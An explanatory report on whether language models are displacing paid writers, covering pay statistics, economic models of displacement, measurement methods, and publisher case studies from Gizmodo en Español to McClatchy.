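# Writers displaced by language models: the evidence from journalism and content work, and whether it is a labour-market harm

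## What writing work is at stake, and how can a language model take it away?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write in response to instructions. It can take a request for 800 words on how to clean a suede sofa and return a passable article in under a minute, at a cost of cents. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought the technology to a general audience in November 2022. Since then, publishers and businesses have used language models to write articles, product descriptions and advertising copy that they previously paid people to write. Losing paid work because a machine now does the task is usually called displacement. It includes dismissals, commissions that never come and vacancies that employers decide not to fill.

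People disagree about how much work writers have lost to language models, which writers lost it, and whether anyone owes them anything for it. These questions are hard to settle partly because writers work under very different arrangements, and official statistics cover some of them well and others hardly at all. The models have also improved quickly, and most of the labour data describe conditions a year or more before the models of late 2026 appeared.

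### Who writes for money, and on what terms

Staff reporters, who draw a salary from a newspaper, magazine, website or broadcaster, are the easiest group to count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of reporters and journalists at $62,200 a year in May 2025, against $50,980 for all occupations. Newspaper publishers paid a median of $46,640 in May 2024, a little below the median for all US workers that year, according to the Bureau's *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*.

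Copywriters write advertising and marketing text, often as employees of an agency or a company's marketing department. Content writers produce web articles, product descriptions and pages meant to rank well in search engines, usually for a fee per piece or per word. US statisticians count both as "writers and authors", along with novelists, playwrights and speechwriters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors* reports median pay of $76,910 for this category in May 2025, with the lowest-paid tenth earning under $44,310.

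The $76,910 median covers only roughly 49,000 salaried jobs. Self-employed people hold 65% of the 140,300 jobs in the category, and the wage survey doesn't collect data on their pay. The median therefore excludes freelance content writers who sell blog posts at a few cents a word.

Britain has comparable figures for employees. The UK government's *Skilled Worker visa* list of July 2025 sets a "going rate" for each occupation, the salary an employer must usually offer to sponsor a foreign worker. Under the *Immigration Rules Appendix Skilled Occupations*, this rate is the occupation's median in the official earnings survey, unless that median is below £17.13 an hour. The medians for the writing occupations are all at least that high, so their going rates are also their median salaries for a 37.5-hour week.

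| Occupation | US median pay, May 2025 | UK going rate, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters and journalists | $62,200 | £34,000 |
| Writers and authors, including copywriters | $76,910 | £36,100 |
| Editors | $77,920 | £39,600 |
| Technical writers | $90,390 | part of the writers' group |

The National Careers Service's *Advertising copywriter* gives a British salary range for copywriters alone, from £24,000 for a beginner to £45,000 for someone experienced. The range is careers guidance rather than a statistic, but it is consistent with the official figure.

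Freelance writers sell their work job by job to editors they know, to agencies, or through websites such as Upwork, where clients post short jobs and self-employed workers bid for them. No official series tracks their earnings, so the evidence comes from surveys. *Freelance journalists* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2024) surveyed UK freelancers in September 2023 and found that those who gave at least half their working time to freelance journalism earned a median of £17,500 a year from it. That is less than the minimum wage for a 35-hour week. Those who did no other work earned about £27,000, according to Press Gazette. Only 458 people responded, around 4% of those who received the questionnaire, and the Reuters Institute cautions that the sample was not representative. The sample was also drawn from the membership lists of a journalists' union and an authors' collecting society, so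 it probably missed most of the people who write product descriptions through freelance platforms.

In a survey of 401 UK freelance journalists, reported by journalism.co.uk in *Half of UK freelance journalists offered less than 10p a word*, half had received at least one offer of less than 10p a word, and 64% had turned work down because it paid too little. At 10p a word, a writer would have to sell 175 articles of 1,000 words to make £17,500 a year, which is more than three a week with no holidays.

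A writer's protection when work stops depends on the contract. British law entitles employees with two years' service to redundancy pay. US federal law requires no severance pay, though dismissed employees can usually claim state unemployment insurance for some months, and some union contracts provide severance. Self-employed writers normally get none of this, although in Britain they can apply for means-tested benefits. Two in five of the freelancers surveyed by Thomas and colleagues had taken on work without a contract, which leaves very few terms they can enforce against a client. On a platform, a client can give the next job to someone else, or to nobody, without having to end the relationship, and no record of a lost job exists.

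### News jobs before 2022

Newsrooms were shrinking long before chatbots could have replaced reporters. Newspapers relied on print advertising, and over two decades advertisers moved to search engines, social networks and classified sites. Thomas and colleagues trace mass redundancies, less frequent publication and the decline of regional news to that shift, which the 2008 financial crisis and later the pandemic made worse. In August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that US reporting jobs would fall from 49,300 in 2024 to 47,400 in 2034. It cited falling advertising revenue and the consolidation of news companies as the reasons, and did not cite AI. The Bureau does expect AI to dampen demand for writers and authors, but it projects almost no change in their number by 2035 because online media and advertising will still need them.

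The jobs that remained also became less secure. The Reuters Institute's *The employment conditions of UK journalists* (2025) compares surveys from 2015 and 2023. Over that period, the share of journalists on permanent contracts fell from 74% to 65%, while the share working freelance rose from 17% to 28%. So when language models came into wide use, more journalists already lacked the protections of a staff job.

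The trend is less clear when all journalists are counted, in print or not. *Pay for UK journalists has grown since 2018 after period of stagnation* (Tobitt, 2024) cites national estimates of 104,500 journalists in the UK at a peak in 2021 and 83,500 in 2023. The occupation was therefore at its largest well into the collapse of print, presumably because websites and other employers were hiring. The estimate then fell by a fifth in two years. These figures are weak evidence that AI caused the drop, because they come from a small sample with a wide margin of error and ChatGPT existed for only the last part of the period.

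### Three routes to lost work

Language models take away writing work most directly when generated text replaces text that somebody would have commissioned. Suppose a furniture shop needs descriptions for 500 new products. It used to send a spreadsheet to a content writer and pay per item. Now a marketing assistant gives the same spreadsheet to a language model, reads the results and corrects the worst of them. The writer loses a client, and may never learn why, but employment statistics don't count this as a job loss. Some publishers have also used generated text in place of whole commissioned articles.

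Under the second route people still write, but fewer of them. A tool that drafts, summarises and suggests headlines helps each writer produce more, so an employer who wants the same output needs fewer hours of work. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments available by September 2025, across many kinds of work, and put the typical productivity gain at 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments inside organisations. If a writer produces 15% more per hour, the same output takes 13% fewer hours. At 30% more, it takes 23% fewer. With a 30% gain, a newsroom of ten could publish as much as before without replacing two people who leave. The loss falls on the applicants who would have got those two jobs, who have no way of knowing that they missed out.

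The boundary between the two routes is blurry. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that weaker performers made some of their gains on simple tasks by "passive pasting", handing in the model's output unchanged. An employer who notices this may well question whether the worker is needed.

The third way a language model can take away writing work is by reducing a publisher's income, even if the publisher doesn't use AI. Many sites earn money when a reader arrives from a search engine and sees an advertisement or clicks through to a shop. If the search engine uses the articles it finds to write its own answer at the top of the page, some readers never visit the sites. A hypothetical site with a million visits a month, earning $20 per thousand visits, makes $20,000. If it loses 30% of its visits, it loses $6,000 a month, enough to pay for 60 articles at $100 each. The publisher then cuts writers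 because it can no longer pay them, and doesn't replace them. Another company's machine has still taken over their task, because it answers the questions that readers would have brought to the articles. This kind of loss is especially hard to tell apart from the effects of the older decline in advertising, which also reduced the budget for writers.

### Whether cheaper text means less work

None of these routes determines how much paid writing there will be in total, because cheaper production can also lead people to buy more. Most of this literature now uses a framework developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. When a machine takes over a task, demand for labour falls (the displacement effect). If the product becomes cheaper as a result, buyers may want more of it, which would raise demand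 for the labour that production still needs (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks in which people have the advantage. Whether employment rises or falls depends on the combined size of these three effects.

When a language model speeds up writing, the amount of paid work left for writers depends on how many articles clients buy at the lower price. Suppose a website buys 100 articles a month. Each takes a writer four hours at $25 an hour, so an article costs $100 and the site buys 400 hours of writing. If a language model halves the time, an article takes two hours and costs $50, ignoring the small price of the software. If the site still wants 100 articles, it buys 200 hours, half as much work as before. If the lower price leads it to buy 200 articles, it still buys 400 hours, and if it buys more than 200, writers get more work than before.

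Economists express the response of buyers as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise for each one percent fall in price. With a constant elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies the number of articles by 2 to the power *e*:

articles = 100 × 2^*e*, and writer hours = (hours per article) × 100 × 2^*e*

At two hours per article the total stays at 400 only if *e* equals 1. Below that, writers lose hours.

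But the price can also halve if the model writes the whole draft and a writer spends an hour fixing it for $25, while software and managing the new process cost another $25. The article again costs $50. Readers and buyers would notice no difference, but the difference for writers is large, as the last column shows.

| Elasticity of demand | Articles a month | Writer hours at 2 per article | Writer hours at 1 per article |
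|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 283 | 141 |
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 566 | 283 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 400 |

If the model cuts the writer's time on each article by three-quarters instead of half, the site has to buy four times as many articles as before, not twice as many, to keep its writers as busy. The buyer saves the same amount in both columns. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn more generally about "so-so" technologies, which are good enough to replace people but save too little money to create much new demand.

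In a third case, the writer does the same work for less pay. The site tells its writer that a machine could do the job and offers $50 for the same four hours, and the writer, who has seen other clients disappear, accepts. Hours stay at 400 while pay per hour falls from $25 to $12.50. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a related mechanism: a technology lowers wages when it enables many more people to do expert work and compete for it. Fluent, correct prose used to be scarce enough that writers could charge for it alone. A count of jobs or hours would miss this loss, so evidence on employment needs to be read alongside evidence on pay.

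If the price of articles halves, demand might double for some kinds of writing. A small business that could never afford a newsletter may start one. For routine web content, a doubling seems doubtful, because what an article earns depends on readers, and their time does not grow when text gets cheaper. One site that doubles its output can take readers from its rivals. But if the rivals use the same software to double theirs, the same audience is spread over twice as many pages, each page earns less, and sites have less reason to buy more.

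The productivity effect may also arise outside writing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that consumers can spend what they save in a different sector. The furniture shop might put the money it saves on product descriptions into photography or delivery drivers. Total employment could then hold up while content writers lose half their work, and a statistic for the whole economy would not show the loss.

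Language models create new tasks, such as checking generated drafts for invented facts, rewriting them in a publication's style and building the instructions that the model follows. The same review reports that requests for AI-specific work on freelance platforms rose as requests for writing fell. That rise does not show whether displaced writers get those jobs, or at what rate. Most theoretical models do little to answer this, because they compare the economy before a change with the economy after everyone has adjusted. In the meantime, the review notes, people go through spells of unemployment and find that their skills do not fit the vacancies.

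### Exposure

Newspaper stories about the jobs most at risk from AI usually rest on estimates of exposure. Researchers take the list of tasks that make up an occupation, typically from the US Department of Labor's O*NET database, and judge whether a language model could do or speed up each one. The exposure score is the share of tasks for which it could. If a copywriter's job had ten tasks and a model could do or speed up eight, the score would be 0.8. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) averages such scores over broad groups of occupations. Construction and extraction has the lowest average, 0.069, and computer and mathematical work has the highest, 0.741.

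A score of 0.8 is a judgement about what is technically feasible. It does not mean that 80% of copywriters will lose their jobs, or even that 80% of their hours are at risk. Cost, law, habit or quality may keep employers from adopting the tool, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise the standard measures for leaving these factors out. A high score is also consistent with opposite outcomes, because speeding up a task might make the writer redundant or make an hour of the writer's time worth more. The score does not account for demand, which in the website example determined whether hours fell by half or rose. Frank and colleagues cite Danish data in which nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them, with no measurable effect on earnings.

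Researchers use exposure scores to sort occupations and decide which workers to compare. If AI is destroying jobs, the damage should appear first and most clearly where exposure is high.

### Measuring the loss: difference-in-differences

The comparison usually uses a method called difference-in-differences. It measures how writers' jobs changed after ChatGPT was released, then subtracts the change over the same period in a second group whose work the technology was unlikely to affect. This helps separate the effect of ChatGPT from other changes in those months, such as rising interest rates and cutbacks at some companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic.

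Here is an invented example from a freelance platform, with video editors as the comparison group. The numbers are jobs won per freelancer per month.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Video editors | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| Difference | | | **−2** |

Writers went from winning ten jobs a month to seven, while video editors' monthly total fell by one. The drop for video editors serves as an estimate of how much the general slowdown affected everybody. On this reasoning, writers would also have lost one job a month without ChatGPT and would now be winning nine. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is therefore a loss of two jobs a month, or 22% of the nine.

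The study's estimate depends on the assumption that, without ChatGPT, writers would have lost one job a month, as the video editors did, and kept nine. This can't be proved, because nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT. Suppose clients had overspent on blog posts during the pandemic and were already cutting back, so that writers would have lost two jobs a month anyway. The true effect would then be one job, half the study's estimate. The choice of units also matters a little. The video editors lost one job in eight, or 12.5%. If writers would have lost the same percentage without ChatGPT, they would have kept 8.75 jobs, which makes the effect 1.75.

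Researchers can check how the two groups moved in the years before the launch. The estimate is doubtful if they were already drifting apart, but if they had risen and fallen together for several years, it is more plausible that they would have gone on doing so without the launch.

In US unemployment insurance records from 2015 to October 2025, Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in occupations highly exposed to AI started to climb in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and levelled off after the launch. The climb also tracked interest rates. When the researchers left rates out of their statistical model, exposure seemed to have a large and highly significant effect after November 2022. Once they allowed exposed occupations to react more strongly to interest rates, that effect was no longer significant. Rates stayed high in the same years in which AI spread, so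 a statistical model may struggle to separate their effects. But the early start of the rise does not depend on that model, and it is a serious problem for any study that assumes exposed and unexposed jobs began to diverge in November 2022.

The finding is weaker evidence about writers. The unemployment records sort people into only 22 broad groups, and writers share theirs with designers, athletes and musicians. The records also count people who claim benefits, which most freelancers cannot do. Data from freelance platforms track writers much more directly, but language models may indirectly affect the comparison group, such as video editors. If writers who run out of work start bidding for video editing jobs, each video editor wins fewer jobs, the gap between the two groups narrows, and the estimated effect is too small. If clients instead spend what they saved on text on more video, the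 editors do better than they otherwise would have, and the estimated effect is too large.

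## Which publishers have replaced writers with generated articles?

The order of events at a single publisher is sometimes enough to show displacement without a comparison group, as when a company dismisses a website's writers and fills the site with generated text in the same week. Such clear cases are rare. More often, the owner explains little or nothing, and former staff and trade reporters have to work out what happened from bylines, article counts and software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text.

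### Earnings reports at the Associated Press

News organisations automated some writing well before ChatGPT. In 2014 the Associated Press, an agency that supplies stories to other news outlets, began producing reports on company earnings with software from the firm Automated Insights. The software put figures such as revenue and profit from a data feed into sentences that people had written in advance, and did not use a language model. This method works for earnings reports because companies publish the same few numbers every quarter, but it would not work for reports on council meetings.

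The agency said that automation raised its volume of earnings reports more than tenfold, according to Wikipedia's *Automated journalism*. If so, at least nine in ten of the reports after the change were ones its reporters had not been writing before. The British service RADAR, a joint venture of the Press Association and the technology firm Urbs Media, generated thousands of local stories a week for subscribing outlets, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. Few local papers could have paid someone to write these. This kind of automation took over some routine tasks but mostly added stories.

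### Gizmodo en Español

On 29 August 2023, the US company G/O Media closed the Spanish-language edition of its technology site Gizmodo and turned it into a feed of automatic translations. A small staff had previously written original stories for the site and adapted articles from the English edition, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2023). Matías S. Zavia, one of the writers, announced the closure and summarised it as "an AI took my job, literally", as quoted in MediaPost's *Gizmodo Replaces Staff Of Its Spanish-Language Site With AI*.

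G/O Media dismissed one editor and three writers, who together had worked there for more than 25 years, according to a joint statement by two unions at the company, which the forum user alyaza reposted in full. The unions said the four worked full-time on yearly contracts, earned half the rate of American staff writers and would not receive adequate severance because of those contracts. Dismissing them therefore saved G/O Media less than dismissing American staff would have, but the company also had less to pay when the four left.

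Dupré's *Gizmodo Is Stripping Journalists' Bylines Off AI-Translated Articles* quotes a memo to the remaining employees in which G/O Media's editorial director, Merrill Brown, called the translations a first step towards local-language editions of the company's sites. The unions replied that Brown and the chief executive, Jim Spanfeller, had repeatedly promised that AI would supplement human writing and not replace it. They also said that nobody edited the Spanish text. When Gizmodo's English-language writers objected to having their names on the translations, G/O Media removed every byline from the Spanish site, including those of the four people it had just dismissed. A source at the company told The Daily Beast that traffic had doubled since the translations began. No published data supports that figure, but if it is right, the company had little commercial reason to reverse the decision.

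This is the best-documented replacement of the group, because the dismissals coincided with the introduction of the software and the owner confirmed using it. It is a less complete example of generated articles, because people were still paid to write the English originals. G/O Media also did not name the translation service, so it may not have been a large language model. The original Spanish reporting disappeared, along with the work of adapting stories for Spanish-speaking readers.

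### Clickout Media's gaming sites

Clickout Media, which describes itself as a PR and marketing agency, took over the gaming sites The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider in late 2025 or shortly before. By February 2026 it had dismissed an unconfirmed number of staff, believed to be as many as 20, according to *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers* (Waugh, 2026), an investigation for the British trade publication Press Gazette. Waugh's sources at Videogamer were anonymous and said the company still owed them money, which gave them a reason to think badly of it.

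They said the new owner began adding AI-written stories about casinos to the sites in late 2025. Early in 2026, they said, it froze budgets and told staff to reapply and compete for new roles, in which they would train AI "writers" to do their old work.

New authors then appeared on Videogamer, including "Callum Mercer" and "Brian Merrygold", whose biography described him as an experienced betting analyst and lifelong gamer. Waugh ran their pictures through IdentifAI, an image-checking service, and their articles through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Both classified the material as generated. The site still promised at the top of every story that its experts spent hours testing games.

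Metacritic, a website that combines critics' scores, carried a review of the game *Resident Evil Requiem* under Merrygold's name but deleted it after people pointed out signs of AI writing. Its co-founder, Marc Doyle, told Waugh that the site never includes AI-generated reviews and cuts ties with publications that submit them, pending an investigation.

Ben Touati, a freelancer in Stockholm, worked for Clickout's German operation from January 2024 until it made him redundant. AI-written articles then kept appearing under his name for several days, according to his account in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026). The articles were still online in July 2026, under someone else's name. Clickout had not answered Waugh's questions in February, but this time it said in an email that it uses "AI-assisted content where appropriate in tandem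 with human checks and edits". That is hard to reconcile with a review by an invented critic, or with the author pictures Waugh found whose file names contained the word "ChatGPT".

Poor articles might suit the company's business. Search engines tend to favour websites with long-established good reputations. A buyer can acquire such a site, publish pages about online casinos on it and earn money from the links, a practice that critics call parasite SEO (search engine optimisation). The text has to rank in search results and carry the link, but it does not have to bring readers back, so there is little reason to pay somebody who knows about games. Clickout, which still trades in Britain under its former name, Finixio, reported revenue of £40 million for 2024, so it was not a struggling local publisher.

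### Cryptocurrency news

The cryptocurrency news site Decrypt began publishing articles under the byline "Decrypt Agent" in March 2026 and laid off several writers in July. By 20 October, 625 articles had appeared under the byline, or about three a day, roughly what one or two reporters might produce if they wrote short news items. Andrey Sergeenkov, an independent researcher, noticed the pattern, and Press Gazette then investigated it. *Crypto news sites using AI to produce content* (Roush, 2026) summarises that investigation.

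Talking Biz News' *Decrypt lays off ME Hayward, most of editorial team* reports that the cuts extended to the managing editor, Andrew Hayward, and most of the editorial staff, presumably in the same round. So the Agent may have taken over part of the staff's output while the rest stopped. The byline started about four months before the layoffs, so Decrypt had time to see what the software could do before deciding whom to keep. That timing fits replacement well, but it would be the same if the site had been running out of money and had tried a cheap substitute in the meantime.

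Cryptocurrency publishers also had other troubles. *The State of Crypto Media*, by Anastasia, who handles communications at the marketing firm Hype, reports that Blockworks closed its news division in October 2025 to concentrate on data and analytics. In the same month, Google removed Cointelegraph from its search index, and the site lost around 90% of its readers. Roush's summary lists both among the publishers that have laid people off, but a publisher that lost that many readers would have to cut staff even without language models.

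The Defiant, a site about decentralised finance (financial services that run on blockchains instead of through banks), gives a more favourable account of the same technology. By its own account, its editorial team of about seven constantly had to choose between general cryptocurrency news, which brought in traffic, and the specialist stories its core readers wanted. It handed the general news to an AI service called DeepNewz so that its reporters could spend all their time on the specialist stories. *Nearly half of crypto stories written by AI* (Roush, 2025) reports that the public relations firm Chainstory attributed 48.8% of The Defiant's articles from January to June 2025 to AI, compared with 13.4% of CoinDesk's. Software could therefore produce nearly half of The Defiant's articles without any reported dismissals, so a high share of generated text is not a reliable sign that writers have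 lost their jobs.

Afik Rechler, Chainstory's co-chief executive, said in 2025 that AI had not replaced human reporters in crypto journalism, according to Digital Watch's *AI plays major role in crypto journalism but cannot replace humans*. Decrypt's layoffs came about a year later, so his statement may well have been accurate when he made it.

### Quartz

Cris Tolomia published at least 52 articles on the business news site Quartz on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, estimates Tolomia's output at 20,000 words a day. In a twelve-hour day, 52 articles would leave less than 14 minutes for each, including the time to find the story. That rate alone makes heavy use of AI close to certain, and a detector called Made By Humans also classified one Quartz feature as entirely AI-written. Waugh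 describes most of the site's output as rewrites of material from other sources.

Quartz lost its newsroom in 2025, when G/O Media sold the publication to Redbrick, a Canadian software company. The dates do not support the conclusion that a language model and one operator replaced the newsroom. Dupré reports in *Quartz Fires All Writers After Move to AI Slop* that every editorial employee except the editor in chief and the executive editor lost their job as a result of the sale. Redbrick planned to fold the brand into Paved, its platform for making money from newsletters, and Quartz claimed more than a million newsletter subscribers. Waugh found that the newsletters still appeared to offer original journalism in 2026, and Quartz had also launched a six-part investigative podcast. Redbrick seems to have wanted the subscribers and the name much more than a daily news site.

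Quartz was already publishing AI-generated articles before the sale. In January 2025, Aftermath counted 22 articles in one day under the byline "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom", on topics ranging from earnings reports to the Sackler family's opioid settlement, in *G/O Media Is Publishing AI Slop Again*. Some used other AI-generated pages as sources, according to Dupré's *Quartz Is Publishing AI-Generated Articles Based on Other AI Slop*. The G/O Media union linked this to the dismissals, accusing Spanfeller of firing Quartz's staff after "loading it up with AI slop". Redbrick's chief executive, Tobyn Sowden, said only that media companies had to embrace innovation to survive, and Redbrick did not respond when Dupré asked whether he meant AI.

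The job losses at Quartz are best explained by a change of owner and strategy, with AI used afterwards to fill the gap the dismissals left. Redbrick might have let the website go inactive if running it had required paying a full newsroom. Generated articles made it cheap to keep the site looking active, and that probably removed a reason to hire anyone back, though nobody can count how many people this affected.

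### How much newspaper text is generated?

Individual cases come to light because someone complains, so they cannot show how common generated articles are. The largest attempt to measure this is by Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. The program divides each article into segments, scores how likely each segment is to be AI-written, then labels the whole article as human-written, AI-generated or mixed.

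Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, about 9.1% in total. The share varied a great deal between types of article and newspaper:

| Group of articles | Labelled AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
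| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |

Small newspapers had an average share of 8.5%, but half were below 3%, so a minority with very high shares pulled the average up. Ownership explains part of this variation. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, two chains of local papers, were both above 15%, while Hearst and Nash Holdings were below 1%. Advance Publications used AI for 81% of its weather stories. A company can therefore adopt the practice across dozens of towns with a single decision.

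Russell and colleagues checked 200 flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI, so most readers would not have known. In the conference version of the paper, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026) report a similar result, with five disclosures in 100 articles. Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, quotes one of the exceptions, a note on an Advance site that "Generative AI was used to produce an initial draft of this story".

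The generated articles also contained more mistakes. The researchers reviewed 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one false or fabricated claim in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human-written. Some errors were invented quotations, and one newspaper got its own publication schedule wrong. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the software, since a paper that publishes generated text without checking it may also have fewer editors, but it suggests that many publishers were not paying anyone to check the drafts thoroughly.

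None of this measures lost jobs. Of the 34,608 writers in the sample, 1,453 produced at least some flagged text, and more than half of those published mainly mixed articles. The researchers also traced the past work of ten reporters, chosen because Pangram had flagged several of their recent articles. The flagged share of their output rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 40.4% in 2025. These reporters had kept their jobs but changed how they worked. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the editor of Cleveland.com, an Advance site, has formalized this with an "AI rewrite desk" that takes writing out of reporters' workloads, though they still gather the news. At the other extreme, the researchers found one title, the *Argonaut*, that appeared to consist entirely of generated articles credited to invented reporters. The 9.1% figure covers all of these arrangements, only some of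 which took work away from writers.

### How far to trust the detectors

A detector like Pangram is a language model. Its developers train it on many examples of human and machine-made text until it can tell them apart by patterns of wording. It classifies an article by style alone, without any record of how the article was written, so the value of its results depends on how often they are wrong.

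False alarms are the more serious error when somebody's reputation is at stake. Pangram's developers report a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% on news text, or one human article in 100,000, and an independent test found 0.08%. Russell and colleagues ran the program on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when very few writers could have used a chatbot, and it flagged five, or 0.10%.

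Even at the highest of these rates, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles in the newspaper sample would be false alarms, so these errors would barely change the overall figure. An individual flag is less reliable where AI use is rare. Pangram flagged only 0.71% of news articles at the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*. If it wrongly flags 0.10% of human-written articles, about one in seven of those flags would be mistaken.

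Detectors also disagree with each other. The researchers ran 1,000 of the articles through a rival program, GPTZero. It agreed with Pangram on 98% of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human, but it labelled 108 of the 500 supposedly AI-generated articles human. The researchers suggest that the two programs treat partly generated text differently, which would explain some of the gap. Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote Pangram's technical report, and the paper lists Pangram Labs as an affiliation. This makes the comparison with outside tests and with pre-ChatGPT articles more important.

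A detector can also miss a replacement completely. The researchers had a language model translate 100 human-written English articles into Spanish, and Pangram's classification changed for only four of them. At that rate, it would probably have classified most of the translations on Gizmodo en Español as human writing, although four people had lost their jobs to them. Pangram assesses only whether text originated with a person or a model, so establishing displacement also requires finding out who did the work before and why they stopped.

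News reports can also be unreliable. In 2026 a story circulated that a conservative media company had bought 47 weekly newspapers in Alabama, replaced much of their staff with AI and driven them all out of business. It included affecting details, such as a retired teacher who printed a newsletter at home for 73 subscribers. A blogger who shared it in a post titled *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* later added a correction saying that some of the supposedly closed newspapers still seemed to exist, and that The Editorial, which published the story, appeared to be a fully AI-generated newsroom. The case should not be listed among publishers that replaced their writers.

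### What the cases have in common

Corporate owners made the decisive choices at Gizmodo, Clickout's sites and Quartz without relying on the judgement of the sites' editors. Clickout and Redbrick had recently bought their sites, Clickout for casino links and Redbrick for newsletter subscribers, rather than for the journalism. Such owners lose little by publishing worse articles. Larger publishers, including McClatchy, CNET, BuzzFeed, Business Insider and Sports Illustrated, have also cut staff and adopted AI, but the connection between the two is more open to dispute.

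Software mostly took over work that started from existing text or data: translations, casino pages, short items on cryptocurrency and rewrites of other outlets' news. Clickout's game reviews are the exception, since a reviewer has to play the game, and replacing writers failed most publicly there. The newspaper audit found a similar pattern, with high rates for weather and low rates for crime.

Unions did not prevent the dismissals at G/O Media. Quartz's staff union was negotiating a new contract when the company sold the site. The four Gizmodo en Español writers worked on yearly contracts that made them cheaper to dismiss than their American colleagues. The unions did publish the numbers, contract terms and broken promises, which is why much more is known about those four writers than about the staff of Videogamer, whose former writers would speak only anonymously.

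The number of writers replaced is available only for Gizmodo en Español (four) and Clickout (up to 20). These numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 49,000 reporting jobs in the US. They are also a poor guide to the total, because a case becomes public only if the site was recognisable and named its authors. A content writer who supplied unsigned product descriptions to a furniture shop would not be counted.

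## When a publisher cuts staff and adopts AI, did the AI cause the cuts?

In early 2026 the newspaper chain McClatchy gave its newsrooms software that rewrites their published articles for new audiences. On 10 September it laid off more than 90 unionised workers. The order of events suggests a cause, but McClatchy was also losing subscribers and repaying debt, and it might have cut as many people without the software. Layoffs at CNET, Sports Illustrated, Business Insider, BuzzFeed and the Washington Post raise the same doubt. Four questions help in judging such cases:

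- Did a machine take over the tasks of the people who left?
- Did the employer give AI as the reason?
- Was revenue falling anyway?
- Did similar publishers that did not use AI cut as many people?

A yes to the first question is the strongest evidence of displacement, and it made Gizmodo en Español a clear case. An employer's explanation is weaker evidence, because employers can have reasons to exaggerate or hide AI's role. Falling revenue could also explain the cuts, but it doesn't rule AI out. A publisher short of money may cut more staff because it has the software, and AI search may have caused some of the fall in revenue. The fourth question comes closest to a difference-in-differences study, but it is the hardest to answer because few large publishers have avoided AI altogether.

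### McClatchy's content scaling agent

McClatchy calls its software a "content scaling agent". According to TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'*, it runs on Claude, Anthropic's language model. A journalist gives it links to one or more articles on a McClatchy site and chooses up to five target audiences, and it writes a new version of 200 to 1,500 words. It can also produce a bullet-point summary, a script for a short video, or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. In April 2026, the Miami Herald ran a story of nearly 1,100 words about a supermarket chain that might retire the scales its customers use to weigh themselves. Eight days later it published a 212-word version in bullet points, with a link to the original.

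Eric Nelson, a vice president of local news, told staff in March that "we need more stories and we need more inventory". He also said some rewritten versions had done better than the originals. Another executive said the company would put reporters' names on the rewritten stories unless their contracts let them refuse.

More than 30 of the 40 journalists at the Sacramento Bee withheld their bylines from the generated stories in protest, according to CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026). Several unions filed grievances, saying the company had introduced a major new technology without the notice their contracts required. On 26 May, journalists in Washington State held a one-day strike over pay and AI. OPB's *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (2026) reports that about a third of the union's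 members earned less than $50,000 a year. Journalists at the Idaho Statesman walked out on the same day.

The tool soon produced a noticeable part of what McClatchy published. *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, from What's New in Publishing, reports that the tool wrote four of the company's top five articles in April. The detection company Originality.ai later estimated that AI may have generated up to 20% of recent articles at McClatchy papers, though Abu-Fadel (2026), who cites the estimate in *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*, warns that detectors are imprecise. Whether the tool saved much labour is less clear. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a published error and reports that writers now had to check generated copy against their own notes for mistakes they would not have made themselves.

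### Counting the September layoffs

Published figures for the layoffs differ, mostly because they cover different groups of workers. The NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026) gives a figure of more than 90 journalists and media workers at 17 publications. Mills Rodrigo (2026) points out in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that this excludes editors who were not in the union and any cuts at McClatchy's 13 non-union papers. The company's total was therefore probably higher.

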